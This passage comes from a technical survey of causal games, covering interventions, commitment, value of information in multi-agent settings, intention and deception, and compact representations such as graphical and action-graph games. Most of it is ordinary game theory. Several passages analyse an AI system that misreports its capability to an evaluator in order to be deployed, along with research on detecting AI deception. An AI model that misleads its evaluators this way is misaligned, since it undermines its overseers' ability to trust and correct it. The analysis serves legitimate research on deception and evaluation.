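More seriously, the prices under the ban are not an equilibrium of the model as described. At £288 and £250, the first insurer's savvy customers are indifferent. If they stay, the second insurer can win them by charging £249, which doubles its profit. If they leave, the first insurer can keep them by charging £287, which more than triples its profit. Similar objections apply to the price of £224, which each insurer has reason to undercut, and to the switching before the ban, which an insurer could prevent by charging £243. The printed prices also imply welfare of £23.20,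 not £23.12. The case study demonstrates well how to turn a regulator's hypotheses into precise queries, but its figures are poor evidence about the ban.

Hammond and colleagues also concede that, in a model this simple, the intervention amounts to solving a slightly different game. They expect the causal structure to save more work in larger models, where a change may leave many decision rules unaffected.

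### Changes that only some agents know about

In practice, some agents often know about a change and others don't. A worker may have a second job offer that the firm has not heard of, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it has not announced. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* handles such cases by building every intervention from four primitive operations:

1. Fix an ordinary variable, by giving it a new table and perhaps new parents. Forcing a worker to go to university is an example.
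2. Fix a mechanism, by setting a probability table or decision rule directly or by changing how an agent chooses its rule.
3. Add a new variable.
4. Remove an existing variable.

The paper proves that these primitives are sound and complete, meaning that each one is a valid intervention and that together they can produce any other. The completeness proof adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one, and then sets the new rationality relations. This shows that every intervention can be described using the four operations, but not that the description will be short or helpful.

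To represent which changes each agent knows about, the analyst orders the operations so that each agent's view of the game matches the game at some point in the sequence. This is always possible, because the analyst can make all the changes that one agent sees, then undo them and make the changes that the next agent sees, and so on. At each of these points, the analyst solves the game as it stands and fixes the policies of the agents who see it that way. The intervention is pre-policy if all the agents see every change and post-policy if none of them sees any.

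The paper illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's payoff is minus the number of years they spend in jail. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect, and their payoffs total −4.

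Suppose the designer tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. In the game as Alice now sees it, there are two equilibria without randomness, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. Bob still defects. If Alice is equally likely to pick either action, the expected total is

½ × (−5 + 0) + ½ × (−2 − 2) = −4.5.

The promise of a reward therefore makes the expected total worse. It doesn't matter whether the promise is genuine, because Bob defects, so nobody collects the reward.

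The example is fragile, though. Even with the reward, Alice never does better by cooperating. If Bob cooperates, she gets 0 either way, and if he defects, she gets −5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. If Alice saw even the slightest chance of Bob defecting, she would defect, and the total would stay at −4. To cooperate, she must also believe that Bob has heard about the reward, since otherwise she would expect him to defect.

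Visibility matters only if the change can affect someone's best response. If the designer instead raised the sentence for mutual defection to three years each, both prisoners would still defect whether or not they knew about the change, and the total would be −6.

Alice's belief about what Bob knows shows a general limit of the method, which solves each agent's view of the game as though everyone who has yet to choose shared that view. The method is still sufficient for the AI evaluation that Foxabbott and colleagues describe, in which the system is mistaken about what the evaluator sees and wants. The system is highly capable with probability 0.1, and gets 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 otherwise. An analyst can solve the game that the system believes it is playing, in which one equilibrium has it always report low capability. The analyst then holds that policy fixed and corrects the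 evaluator's information and payoffs. The evaluator rejects the system whenever it lies, so the system's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 if it had been honest.

If the system suspected that the evaluator was hiding some of what it knew, or if the evaluator misjudged what the system believed, the analyst would need Foxabbott and colleagues' richer model of beliefs about beliefs.

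Computation is another limit. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* acknowledges that its algorithm is intractable in general. Fox proves that it is hard even to determine whether one agent can achieve more than a given expected payoff against fixed opponents. The problem remains NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) for graphs close to trees in structure.

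### Commitment

An agent sometimes benefits from an intervention on its own policy, provided that others know about it. In a game with a leader and a follower, the leader can commit to a policy and reveal it before the follower chooses. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses the following payoffs, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
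| Leader plays Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader does better with Top whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to Bottom, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3.

Committing to a random policy is even better for the leader. If it commits to tossing a fair coin, the follower expects 1 from Right and 0.5 from Left, so it plays Right and the leader expects 3.5. The best commitment is to play Top with probability two thirds, which gives the leader about 3.67 if we assume that the follower, who is then indifferent between Left and Right, chooses Right. The leader could ensure this choice by playing Top very slightly less often, which would barely reduce its expected payoff.

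In the mechanised graph, commitment removes the arrows into the leader's rule and fixes the rule at a chosen value. The arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's rule remains, and commitment benefits the leader only through this arrow. If the leader commits to Bottom in secret, the follower still plays Left. The paper gives the leader's payoff in this case as 2, but its payoff table shows 1, so a secret commitment is worse for the leader than no commitment.

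### Interventions in game trees

Game trees can also represent both kinds of intervention. The modeller replaces the probabilities at the relevant points in the tree, either before or after the agents choose their strategies. The modeller must first specify which points represent the same real-world variable, because the tree does not record this. In the job market tree, for example, the worker decides at two points, one for each temperament, so forcing the worker to go to university means changing both. With this information, the tree gives the same answers as the causal game for forced study and for the lottery.

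A tree cannot represent some other interventions because it puts all its variables in a single order, and a new rule at one point can depend only on what came earlier. Suppose a tree for the insurance market places the first insurer's price before the second's. It can represent a regulator's rule that the second insurer must match the first, but not a rule that the first must match the second, because the second price has not yet been set at that point in the tree. A modeller could redraw the tree with the prices reversed, but it could then no longer represent the rule that the second insurer must match the first. The causal game has no arrow between the two prices, so a modeller can add one in either direction.

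Some questions have no answer in a tree because a variable may have no value on some paths. For example, a decision has no value if the game ends before anyone makes it. Trees also don't record which decision rules depend on which probabilities, so the analyst can't use them to find the rules that stay the same after a pre-policy intervention, as the mechanised graph allows.

Counterfactuals are harder still, because two trees with identical probabilities can give different answers. Suppose a gambler bets on heads and a fair coin lands tails. What would have happened if the gambler had bet on tails? Hammond and colleagues describe an existing method for trees that keeps what the analyst has learned about points before the change and restores the original probabilities after it. If the coin toss comes first in the tree, the coin still lands tails and the gambler wins. If the bet comes first,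 the coin is in effect tossed again, and the gambler wins only half the time. The modeller can remove this discrepancy by moving all the randomness into chance events at the top of the tree, an idea borrowed from structural causal games.

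## Incentives when several agents decide

The incentive theorems do not cover games with several agents, which is the biggest gap in the case for causal games. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proved the four graph tests for one agent that makes one decision. This is enough to model supervised learning, or the choice of a single policy for a whole task, but not a market with two pricing algorithms. Most of the progress between 2021 and 2024 concerns a single agent that makes several decisions, and in 2024 Carey still listed the extension to several agents as future work.

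### Several decisions by one agent

When an agent makes several decisions, ignoring one useless observation can make another useless. Suppose a robot sees the weather in the morning and decides whether to set a flag. In the evening it sees the flag and the weather, and decides whether to water a garden. The flag affects only the evening decision, and the robot can ignore it then because it can see the weather. If it does, the morning decision has no effect on the garden, so seeing the weather in the morning is useless too. An analyst who tested each observation only once, in the original graph, would not find that the morning observation is useless.

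In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt prove that repeating the single-decision test works for an agent that makes several decisions, provided it has sufficient recall. The analyst deletes an information edge that fails the test, tests the others again, and continues until every remaining edge passes. The order of deletion does not affect the result. If a decision observes a chance variable, the graph admits value of information for that variable exactly when the edge between them remains.

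The proof is harder than for a single decision because useful information may affect utility only through another decision. In that case, the proof must construct a model in which the agent has a reason to pass the information on at that decision.

The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. If utility depends only on two of the agent's decisions, the agent can plan both in advance and gains nothing from remembering the first when it makes the second, even though the test suggests that the memory could help.

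Remembering an earlier decision can be valuable if the agent has forgotten what that decision was based on. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, describe an agent that sees a fair coin when it makes its first decision, but sees only that first decision when it makes its second. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always match the coin by using its first decision to record the result, whereas it would match half the time if it couldn't see that decision. It lacks sufficient recall because it can't infer the result from its first decision without knowing the rule it used to make that decision. No earlier test could settle whether this graph admits value of information. Carey and colleagues prove that one condition in the strongest known test for such graphs is necessary, but it remains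 open whether the whole test is complete.

For the other incentives, even the definition is unsettled, because the policy at one decision can affect the incentives at another, as in the lock example. Carey distinguishes four versions, in which the incentive is present under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy, optimal or not. Each version implies the next, so ruling out the last rules out all four. The single-decision tests for response and instrumental control incentives can do this.

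### Treating other agents as part of the environment

The usual way to apply the single-agent tests to a game is to fix the policies of every agent except one. The other agents' decisions then have probability tables, just as chance variables do, and the game becomes a causal influence diagram for the remaining agent. The earlier calculation for the two platforms did this by fixing one platform's policy at polarising.

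If we fix the other agents' policies at a given equilibrium, we can correctly identify the remaining agent's incentives there from the resulting single-agent model. This model has the same arrows whichever policies the other agents follow. So if no directed path runs from the agent's decision through a variable X to its own utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X in any equilibrium.

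Positive results are less reliable because the tests allow the other agents to follow any policy, including irrational ones. Suppose a seller picks a slogan, and a buyer sees it before choosing between two products. The seller's payoff depends on which product the buyer chooses, and the buyer's depends only on the product. The path slogan → purchase → seller's payoff passes the test, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the purchase. But the game always has an equilibrium in which the buyer picks the better product and ignores the slogan. Carey expects a multi-agent test to rule out some incentives that the single-agent tests cannot, because a chance variable might behave in ways that a rational agent would not.

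A more serious problem is that the other agents may adapt. Most of the incentives concern hypothetical changes to the environment, such as giving an agent a new observation. In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues ask why the other agents' policies would stay the same after such a change. They exempt response incentives, which concern changes made after the agents have fixed their policies. For the other incentives, they say an analyst can use the single-decision tests if no other mechanism adapts to the change. The mechanised graph can help check this.

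An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, shows how an analysis of one agent's incentives can fail when it holds another agent's behavior fixed. The actor chooses actions, and the critic scores them. The actor's objective is to get a high score, and the critic's is to predict the actual reward. Suppose action A leads to a state that yields a reward of 10, and action B to one that yields 4. The critic learns to score the actions 10 and 4, and the actor chooses A. With these scores fixed, the actor gets a score of 10 for choosing A whatever state follows, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But if the environment changed so that A led to a reward of only 1, the critic would learn the new score and the actor would switch to B. The actor therefore behaves as though it were trying to reach rewarding states.

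Modelling the critic as a second agent does not solve this. Carey notes that in the similar case of Q-learning, treating the value estimate as another agent's decision does not change the results of the graph test. The test follows arrows between variables, but here the environment influences the critic's rule, which in turn influences the actor's rule.

### Information that hurts its holder

An agent deciding alone is never worse off for observing more, because it can ignore what it sees, but in a game, extra information can leave an agent worse off.

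Suppose player 2 can enter a game or stay out. If player 2 stays out, both players get a payoff of 0. If player 2 enters, player 1 either takes a safe option, which gives each player a payoff of 2, or guesses the result of a fair coin toss. A correct guess gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of −6, and a wrong guess reverses these payoffs.

If player 1 cannot see the coin, guessing yields 0 on average, so player 1 takes the safe option. Player 2 therefore enters, and both get 2. (In another equilibrium, player 2 stays out because player 1 plans to guess, but that plan is an empty threat.) If player 1 can see the coin and player 2 knows it, player 2 stays out to avoid losing 6, and both get 0. If player 1 sees the coin in secret, player 2 still enters and player 1 gets 6.

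Seeing the coin is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to player 1 if player 2's policy is fixed, but 0 − 2 = −2 if player 2 can adapt. Player 1 could promise to ignore the coin, but player 2 has no reason to believe the promise, since player 1 would gain by breaking it. Player 1 would benefit from hiding the information or proving that it had not looked.

The effect also depends on how likely player 2 thinks player 1 is to be informed. If player 1 sees the coin with a known probability p, player 2 expects 2(1 − p) − 6p = 2 − 8p from entering, and enters if p is below one quarter. As p rises from zero towards one quarter, player 1's expected payoff rises from 2 to almost 3. If p is above one quarter, player 2 stays out and player 1 gets nothing.

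The economist Jean-Pierre Ponssard examined the value of information in competitive situations in 1976. Information cannot hurt its holder in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the holder can ignore it and still guarantee the same expected payoff. The coin game is different because both players gain from the safe option, and player 1's information removes that opportunity.

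Adaptation can also make information valuable when the single-agent test rules this out. Suppose an adviser recommends one of two insurance plans to a client, who can buy either plan or neither. A fair coin determines which plan suits the client. The suitable plan is worth 2 to the client and the other is worth −4. The adviser earns a commission of 1 if the client buys either plan. If the adviser doesn't know which plan is suitable, the client expects to lose 1 by buying, so buys nothing.

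If the client's policy is fixed, knowing which plan is suitable can't increase the adviser's commission, because the coin affects only the client's payoff. The graph test is therefore correct in showing no value of information. But if the client knows that the adviser is informed, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser recommends the suitable plan and the client buys it. The adviser has no reason to lie because both plans pay the same commission. The information is therefore worth 1 to the adviser. Carey warns of this kind of error, which arises when agents influence one another's policies through routes missing from the original causal graph.

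### Incentives that differ between equilibria

The adviser game has another equilibrium, in which the client ignores all recommendations and the adviser's information is worth nothing. When a game has several equilibria, an analyst must specify which equilibria a claim about incentives covers.

The job market example shows the same problem for instrumental control incentives. The graph contains a path from the worker's education through the job offer to the worker's payoff, so it admits an incentive on the offer. The next table gives a lazy worker's expected payoff in four equilibria, along with what the payoff would be if the worker's choice stayed the same but the firm made the offer it would have made had the worker chosen the opposite about university.

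| Equilibrium | Lazy worker's payoff | Payoff if only the offer responded | Incentive on the offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody studies, and the firm would hire any graduate | 5 | 5 | No |
| Nobody studies, and the firm would reject any graduate | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Some hard workers study | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Everyone studies | 3 | At most 1 | Yes |

In the first equilibrium, the firm hires everyone, so the worker can't influence the offer. The worker therefore has the incentive in only some equilibria. The first two equilibria differ only in how the firm would treat graduates, whom it never meets, so an observer could not tell which one was being played.

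Hammond and colleagues ask what holds in every equilibrium, and this approach also works for incentives. However, the single-agent definitions refer to "every optimal policy", so the analyst must also decide how to handle that phrase with several agents.

Suppose the game is in the equilibrium where everyone studies. The firm's expected payoff is 0.5, and it would be the same if the firm hired everyone while the workers kept studying. An optimal policy for the firm can therefore ignore education, so by the single-agent definition the firm has no response incentive on it. But the equilibrium exists only because the firm responds to education, since no worker would study if the firm hired everyone. The firm must therefore respond to education if the analysis is restricted to policies that keep the game in equilibrium, even though it has no incentive to respond when all of its best responses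 are considered.

### Choosing a definition

These examples suggest several ways to define incentives in games, each with a cost:

- Let the other agents follow any policies. If each agent makes one decision, the single-agent tests are then sound and complete, because any probability table is a possible policy. But they flag incentives that rational agents would eliminate, as in the slogan example.
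- Require the incentive to be present in at least one equilibrium. This assumes that agents are rational, but it may draw attention to an equilibrium that nobody will ever play.
- Require the incentive in every equilibrium. A positive finding then means more, but a single unusual equilibrium can prevent one, as in the job market. The analyst also has to reason about all the equilibria, which may be impractical in a large game.
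- Change the game, solve it again and compare the agent's payoffs. This takes adaptation into account, but the analyst must know the payoffs and probabilities, and which agents know about the change.

Solving the game again may still not give a single answer. In the adviser game, the adviser gets 0 without the information and either 0 or 1 with it, depending on the equilibrium. The information has value if the analyst compares the best equilibria, but not if the analyst compares the worst.

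It is also unclear how to apply this approach to instrumental control incentives. They are defined by what would happen if only one variable responded to a different decision, a situation the other agents would never face in the real game. An analyst could build a new game in which the agent makes two separate decisions, one that acts only through that variable and one that acts in every other way. But if the other agents know about the two decisions, they may respond differently, and the analyst may learn little about the original game.

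To rule out an incentive while the other agents' policies stay fixed, a designer should make no assumptions about what those policies are, because the graph alone may then be enough. To predict what will happen when a deployed system is given a new input, the designer needs to solve the game again.

### Intention and deception

Researchers have used the same causal models to define intention and deception. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend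 to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway.

The full definition also covers agents that act for several reasons, none sufficient alone, and outcomes that an agent intends only in some circumstances. In one example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive but a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this.

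Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graph test as an instrumental control incentive, but only for one agent with one decision. The submarines in the spy example are therefore part of the environment, and the analysis leaves out the possibility that their commanders learn to distrust the signals.

An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs, so the graph must represent the agent's own model of the situation, which in a game may differ from the other agents' models.

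*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses definitions of belief, intention and deception for structural causal games, and illustrates them with a game between an attacker and a defender who is usually strong but occasionally weak. The defender chooses whether to defend or retreat. The attacker, who sees this choice but not the defender's strength, then decides whether to attack. In the example's equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats.

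To test whether the defender intends to prevent an attack, the analyst fixes the attacker's policy at never attacking. The defender would then choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. This shows that the defender bluffs in order to prevent an attack, and therefore intends to prevent one.

This definition covers games with two agents, but the analysis still holds one agent's policy fixed. The graph test for intention can therefore rule out that the defender intends to influence the attacker's decision if no path runs from the defender's decision through the attacker's decision to the defender's payoff. The test cannot establish that the defender deceives anyone, because deception also depends on what the attacker believes.

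### Which results carry over to games

The table shows which parts of the single-agent theory remain theorems in games where each agent makes one decision, and which parts are only analogies or are false.

| Single-agent result | Other agents' policies fixed | Other agents adapt |
|---|---|---|
| If a variable fails the value-of-information test, observing it is worthless | Theorem | False, as the adviser game shows |
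| More information never hurts | Theorem | False, as the coin game shows |
| If no path runs from the decision through a variable to utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it | Theorem | Analogy only; an actor can still behave as if it had one |
| If such a path exists, some choice of numbers produces the incentive | Theorem, if the others may follow any policies | False if the incentive must be present in every equilibrium, as the slogan example shows |
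| The graph test for intention is sound and complete | Theorem, if the others may follow any policies | Analogy only |

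## How graphical games and action-graph games stay small

Most of the examples so far have had two or three agents, but hundreds of recommenders may compete for the same users. No computer could hold the full payoff table of a game that size, so a modeller has to rely on payoff locality, which means that an agent's payoff depends on only a few other agents, or on how many agents take each of a few actions. Graphical games and action-graph games use payoff locality directly. Causal games can use it too, though they sometimes need extra variables to do so.

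### Few neighbours

In a graphical game, each player is joined by edges to its neighbours in an undirected graph, and its payoff table covers only its own actions and theirs. If there are n players with at most m actions each, and each neighbourhood has at most k players, including the player itself, the tables hold at most n × mᵏ numbers in total.

Kearns and colleagues had in mind settings such as salespeople who compete only with those in adjoining regions, or employees who deal only with their supervisor and their own staff. Players who are far apart in the graph can still influence each other, because a change in one player's behaviour may lead its neighbours to change theirs, and so on. Any game can be written this way by joining every player to every other, but the tables are then as large as before.

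Suppose 100 agents form a ring. Each has two actions, and its payoff depends only on its own action and those of its two neighbors. The graphical game needs 100 × 2³ = 800 payoff values, while the full payoff table would need 100 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³².

A MAID of the ring is just as small. It has 100 decisions, which have no parents because everyone moves at once, and 100 utility variables, each with three decisions as parents and therefore eight rows. Blum, Shelton and Koller (2006), in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, use this construction to turn any graphical game into a MAID. A causal game therefore need not be larger than a graphical game if all the agents move once and simultaneously.

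### Counts instead of identities

A graphical game saves space only if some players never affect some others. Bhat and Leyton-Brown give an example of a game that doesn't meet this condition but still has a lot of structure. Ice cream vendors choose where to set up along a beach, and each is affected only by vendors at the same spot or an adjacent one. Any vendor could set up beside any other, so in a graphical game they are all neighbours. But a vendor at the north end doesn't care how the vendors at the south end arrange themselves, or which particular rival is in the adjacent spot.

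An action-graph game captures both facts. Its graph has a node for each action, and players who have the same option share a node. All players simultaneously place a token on one of the actions available to them. An arrow from action β to action α means that the number of tokens on β affects the payoff from choosing α, and an action may have an arrow to itself. The actions with arrows to α are its neighbours. Each action has one table, which gives a payoff for every possible combination of token counts on its neighbours, and every player who chooses that action receives the payoff in its table.

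Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat (2011), in *Action-Graph Games*, prove a bound on the size of this representation. With n players, a distinct actions and at most I neighbours per action, the tables contain at most

a × (n − 1 + I)! / ((n − 1)! × I!)

numbers. The fraction is the number of ways to divide the other n − 1 players among the I neighbouring actions and a last group for everyone who did something else. If I stays fixed as the population grows, the size grows no faster than nᴵ, whereas the full table grows exponentially.

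To see how much each kind of structure contributes, suppose 20 vendors choose among 20 spots in a row. A graphical game needs 20 × 20²⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10²⁷. A model in which a vendor's payoff depends only on its own spot and the number of vendors at each of the 20 spots would need about 707 billion. The action-graph game needs 1,540 numbers for each of the 18 inner spots and 210 for each of the two end spots, or 28,140 in total.

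Action-graph games can also represent any graphical game without needing more numbers. The modeller gives each agent a separate node for each of its actions, which produces 200 nodes for the ring. An agent's two neighbours can choose four combinations of actions, so each node needs four numbers, and the total is again 800.

Some payoffs depend on many actions but only through a summary of them. Jiang and colleagues describe players who each open a coffee shop in one block of a city grid or stay out of the market. A shop's payoff depends on how many rivals are in the same block, in the surrounding blocks and everywhere else. Payoffs in each block therefore depend on the choices of every other block, which makes the basic representation large. Adding function nodes makes it smaller. Players cannot choose these nodes, which calculate summaries such as the total number of shops in the surrounding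 blocks. With two such totals for each block, a game with 80 players on a five-by-five grid takes about 2 million numbers, compared with 1.2 × 10¹¹⁵ for the full table.

Function nodes also help when players get different payoffs from the same action. Each player then has their own node for the action, and a function node counts how many players chose that action.

### A hundred platforms and one user

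The earlier example of two platforms that share a user extends to 100 platforms. If k of them post polarising content, the user becomes extreme with probability 0.2 + 0.6k/100. As in model A of that example, each platform gets 10 clicks, plus another 10 if the user is extreme, so each platform's expected number of clicks is 12 + 0.06k.

The table below compares the size of this game with that of the ring. For causal games, size is the number of combinations of parent values for which the model must specify something.

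| Representation | Ring of 100 agents | 100 platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | 1.3 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³² |
| Graphical game | 800 | 1.3 × 10³² |
| Action-graph game | 800 | 200 |
| Causal game, plain tables | 800 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Causal game, running totals | Not needed | 10,401 |

For the platforms, the graphical game is no smaller than the full payoff table, because each platform's clicks depend on what all the others post. The action-graph game has only two action nodes, and both payoffs depend only on the number of platforms that polarise. That number ranges from 1 to 100 for a platform that polarises and from 0 to 99 for one that doesn't, so each node needs 100 entries, for a total of 200.

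If a causal game is drawn directly, the user's opinion has 100 parents and its table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. The modeller can avoid this by adding variables that keep a running total. The first records whether platform 1 polarises, the second adds platform 2, and so on. The user's opinion then depends only on the last total. Before platform i is added, the total can take i values, and the platform has two options, so the i-th variable's table has 2i rows. The tables for all 100 variables have 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 rows in total. The opinion's table adds 101 rows, one for each possible final total, and the platforms' utility variables add two each.

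Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer (2009), in *Temporal Action-Graph Games*, study this technique in games where agents move in sequence. In their main example, twenty cars approach a tollbooth with three lanes in four waves of five. Drivers see how many cars are already in each lane, and dislike sharing a lane with cars that arrived earlier or at the same time. A MAID drawn directly grows exponentially with the number of cars. With running totals, no counting variable needs more than two parents, and the diagram grows only polynomially. The paper uses a similar method when the variables that affect an agent's utility vary with the action it chooses, as on the beach. The modeller splits the agent's utility into one variable per action, each of which is zero unless the agent takes that action.

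So causal games can represent crowds at a manageable size if the modeller adds the right variables, but action-graph games are still much smaller. With 1,000 platforms, the causal game with running totals would have about a million parent settings, while the action-graph game would need 2,000 numbers. This is partly because the running totals add up the platforms in a fixed order, even though the order makes no difference to the user.

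The extra variables also clutter the incentive analysis. Platform 1's decision affects the user's opinion and the platform's clicks through all 100 running totals, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on each total. These results are correct but uninteresting because the totals are only bookkeeping, and an analyst would have to filter them out.

In return, the causal game contains the user's opinion. The action-graph game averages over that opinion, so its 200 numbers would be the same in a 100-platform version of model B.

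### Storing a game and solving it

A small representation doesn't guarantee that we can work out how the agents will behave. An algorithm must calculate expected payoffs many times to find an equilibrium, and even one calculation can be slow. If the other 99 platforms all randomise, there are 2⁹⁹ combinations of what they might post.

Jiang and colleagues avoid listing these combinations by adding one player at a time and keeping only the probability of each count. If q(c) is the probability that c of the platforms added so far polarise, and the next platform polarises with probability p, the new probability of c is

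(1 − p) × q(c) + p × q(c − 1).

For 99 platforms this takes 9,900 multiplications. In general, the time is polynomial in the size of the action-graph game. The intermediate probabilities are the probabilities of the running totals in the causal game, so an algorithm that worked through the causal game's variables in order would do essentially the same arithmetic. The action-graph game is smaller because it doesn't store these steps.

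Finding an equilibrium is much harder. Jiang and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for action-graph games, even for an approximate equilibrium, with the tolerance given as part of the input. A PPAD-complete problem always has a solution, but computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can find one quickly in every case. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* reports the same result for graphical games. Finding an equilibrium in a MAID is no easier in general, because every graphical game is also a MAID. A compact form still helps, because solving time depends on the size of the input.

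Checking for further equilibria is also hard. Blum and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium, even if each player has only two actions and no neighbourhood contains more than five players. They prove a similar result for MAIDs. This is a problem for the proposal to ask which incentives are present in every equilibrium, because in a large game analysts may have no practical way to tell whether they have found every equilibrium.

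Finding an equilibrium is easier when the graph of a graphical game is a tree. An algorithm by Kearns and colleagues starts with the players who have only one neighbour. For each probability with which that neighbour might act, it records which of the player's probabilities would be best responses. It then works inwards, keeping only the combinations that are consistent with what it has recorded. When it reaches the last player, it picks one of the remaining probabilities and retraces its steps to find everyone else's.

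A practical version keeps these records finite by allowing only probabilities on a grid, so it finds approximate equilibria. For two-action games, the original proof needed a grid whose size grew exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. In 2014, *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* showed that linear growth is enough.

The ring is close to a tree, since folding it flat gives a chain of 50 pairs. Blum and colleagues describe an approximate method by Vickrey and Koller whose running time on graphs like this grows only in proportion to the number of agents. For action-graph games, *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme that works if the action graph is similarly close to a tree and there are few types of agent.

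Koller and Milch's method of splitting a MAID does not help with the ring. Players in the ring, unlike the landowners in the road game, see nothing before moving, so each decision is strategically relevant to the decisions on either side of it. The relevance graph links all 100 decisions in cycles, and the method leaves them as a single group. Koller and Milch had no way to exploit the structure inside such a group.

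Blum and colleagues' algorithm finds an equilibrium by starting with an altered game, in which each agent gets such a large bonus for one action that the equilibrium is obvious. It then removes the bonuses gradually and follows the equilibrium as it shifts. At every step, it uses the graph to quickly calculate how each agent's expected payoff would respond to small changes in the others' policies. There is no useful bound on the number of steps. In practice, the algorithm sometimes cycled, and they had to restart it in 29% of the graphical games they tried.

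The next table gives some of the largest games that researchers have reported solving in each form. The dates are those of publication.

| Form | Source | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical game | Blum and colleagues, 2006 | Ring, three actions each, random payoffs | Equilibria for up to 45 agents, accurate to machine precision |
| MAID that cannot be split | Blum and colleagues, 2006 | Chain of alternating decisions and chance events | Equilibria for up to 21 agents, with a small minimum probability for every action |
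| Action-graph game | Jiang and colleagues, 2011 | 20 agents, 13 actions each | One equilibrium in 14.3 minutes |

Listing every payoff in the last of these games would take about 4 × 10²³ numbers. The paper's introduction gives 9.4 × 10¹³⁴, which cannot be right for a game of this size. The table shows that a game with 100 agents was well beyond the exact methods of the time unless it had further structure. Because the games differ, the table can't be used to tell which form is fastest.

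Running totals make a causal game small enough to store, but general-purpose software can still be slow or run out of memory when analysing it. The 2009 tollbooth experiments measured the time taken to calculate expected payoffs, not to find equilibria. With three lanes and five cars per wave, a standard algorithm ran out of memory after one wave with the direct diagram and after five waves with running totals. A specialised algorithm that processed the waves in order handled at least 20. It took 1,279 seconds for 14 waves, about as long as the standard algorithm with running totals took for five.

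The most useful further structure is symmetry, where all players have the same actions and payoffs. In *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (2023), Wiedenbeck and Brinkman search for equilibria in which all players use the same policy. They store the payoffs in arrays suited to graphics processors, and calculate in advance how many arrangements of players produce each set of counts, where a count is the number of players choosing an action. This made the search about ten thousand times faster. For games with four actions and 512 players, they could run 100 searches in a reasonable time. The same techniques work for symmetric action-graph games.

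Their searches are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, but in practice they often find several. They handle many players much better than many actions, because each extra action adds a dimension to the space of policies. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman suggest searching for equilibria that use only a few of the actions, then checking that no player would gain by switching to any of the others. These methods are ideal for the 100 platforms, which have two actions each and identical payoffs, but not for a population of AI agents with different objectives and many possible actions.

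### Small incentives in a large population

The graph tests do not depend on the number of platforms. The causal game for 100 platforms contains a path from each platform's posts through the user's opinion to its own clicks, as it does for two, so every platform admits an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. With these numbers, every platform also has one. If all the platforms polarise, each expects 18 clicks, but a platform would expect 17.94 if its posts stayed the same and the user's opinion responded as though they were neutral.

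The difference is 6/n clicks for n platforms, so it falls from 3 clicks with two platforms to 0.06 with 100.

A small incentive for each agent can still have a large combined effect. Each platform gains 0.06 clicks by polarising, whatever the others do, so all 100 polarise in the only equilibrium. The user then becomes extreme 80% of the time, the same as with two platforms.

This prediction depends on the platforms responding to very small differences. Suppose polarising posts lose a platform 0.1 clicks, perhaps because a few users find them tiresome. Two platforms would still polarise, since each gains 3 clicks by doing so. With 100 platforms, none would, and the chance of an extreme user would fall to 20%. The two causal games would therefore lead to opposite behaviour, even though they have the same kinds of arrows and the same results from the graph tests.

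Who controls the platforms also matters more than how many there are. When one more platform polarises, all 100 gain 0.06 clicks each, or 6 in total. A separate owner ignores the 5.94 clicks that go to the others, but a company that owned all 100 platforms would gain all 6, which is more than the 0.1 clicks it loses by polarising. It would polarise on every platform and get 17.9 clicks from each instead of 12. In the causal game, merging the platforms under one owner changes only which agent owns each decision and utility variable. The paths from posts through opinion to clicks stay the same, but the incentive to polarise becomes a hundred times as strong.

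Weak incentives also make approximate equilibria unreliable as predictions. Without the cost of 0.1, no platform can ever gain more than 0.06 clicks by changing its policy, so every combination of policies is an equilibrium to within 0.06 clicks, including the one in which no platform polarises. According to Blum and colleagues, approximate methods had handled graphical games with up to 400 agents, with errors of up to 2% of the maximum payoff. The maximum here is 18 clicks, so the equivalent error is 0.36 clicks. A method with that much error could put the chance of an extreme user anywhere from 20% to 80%.

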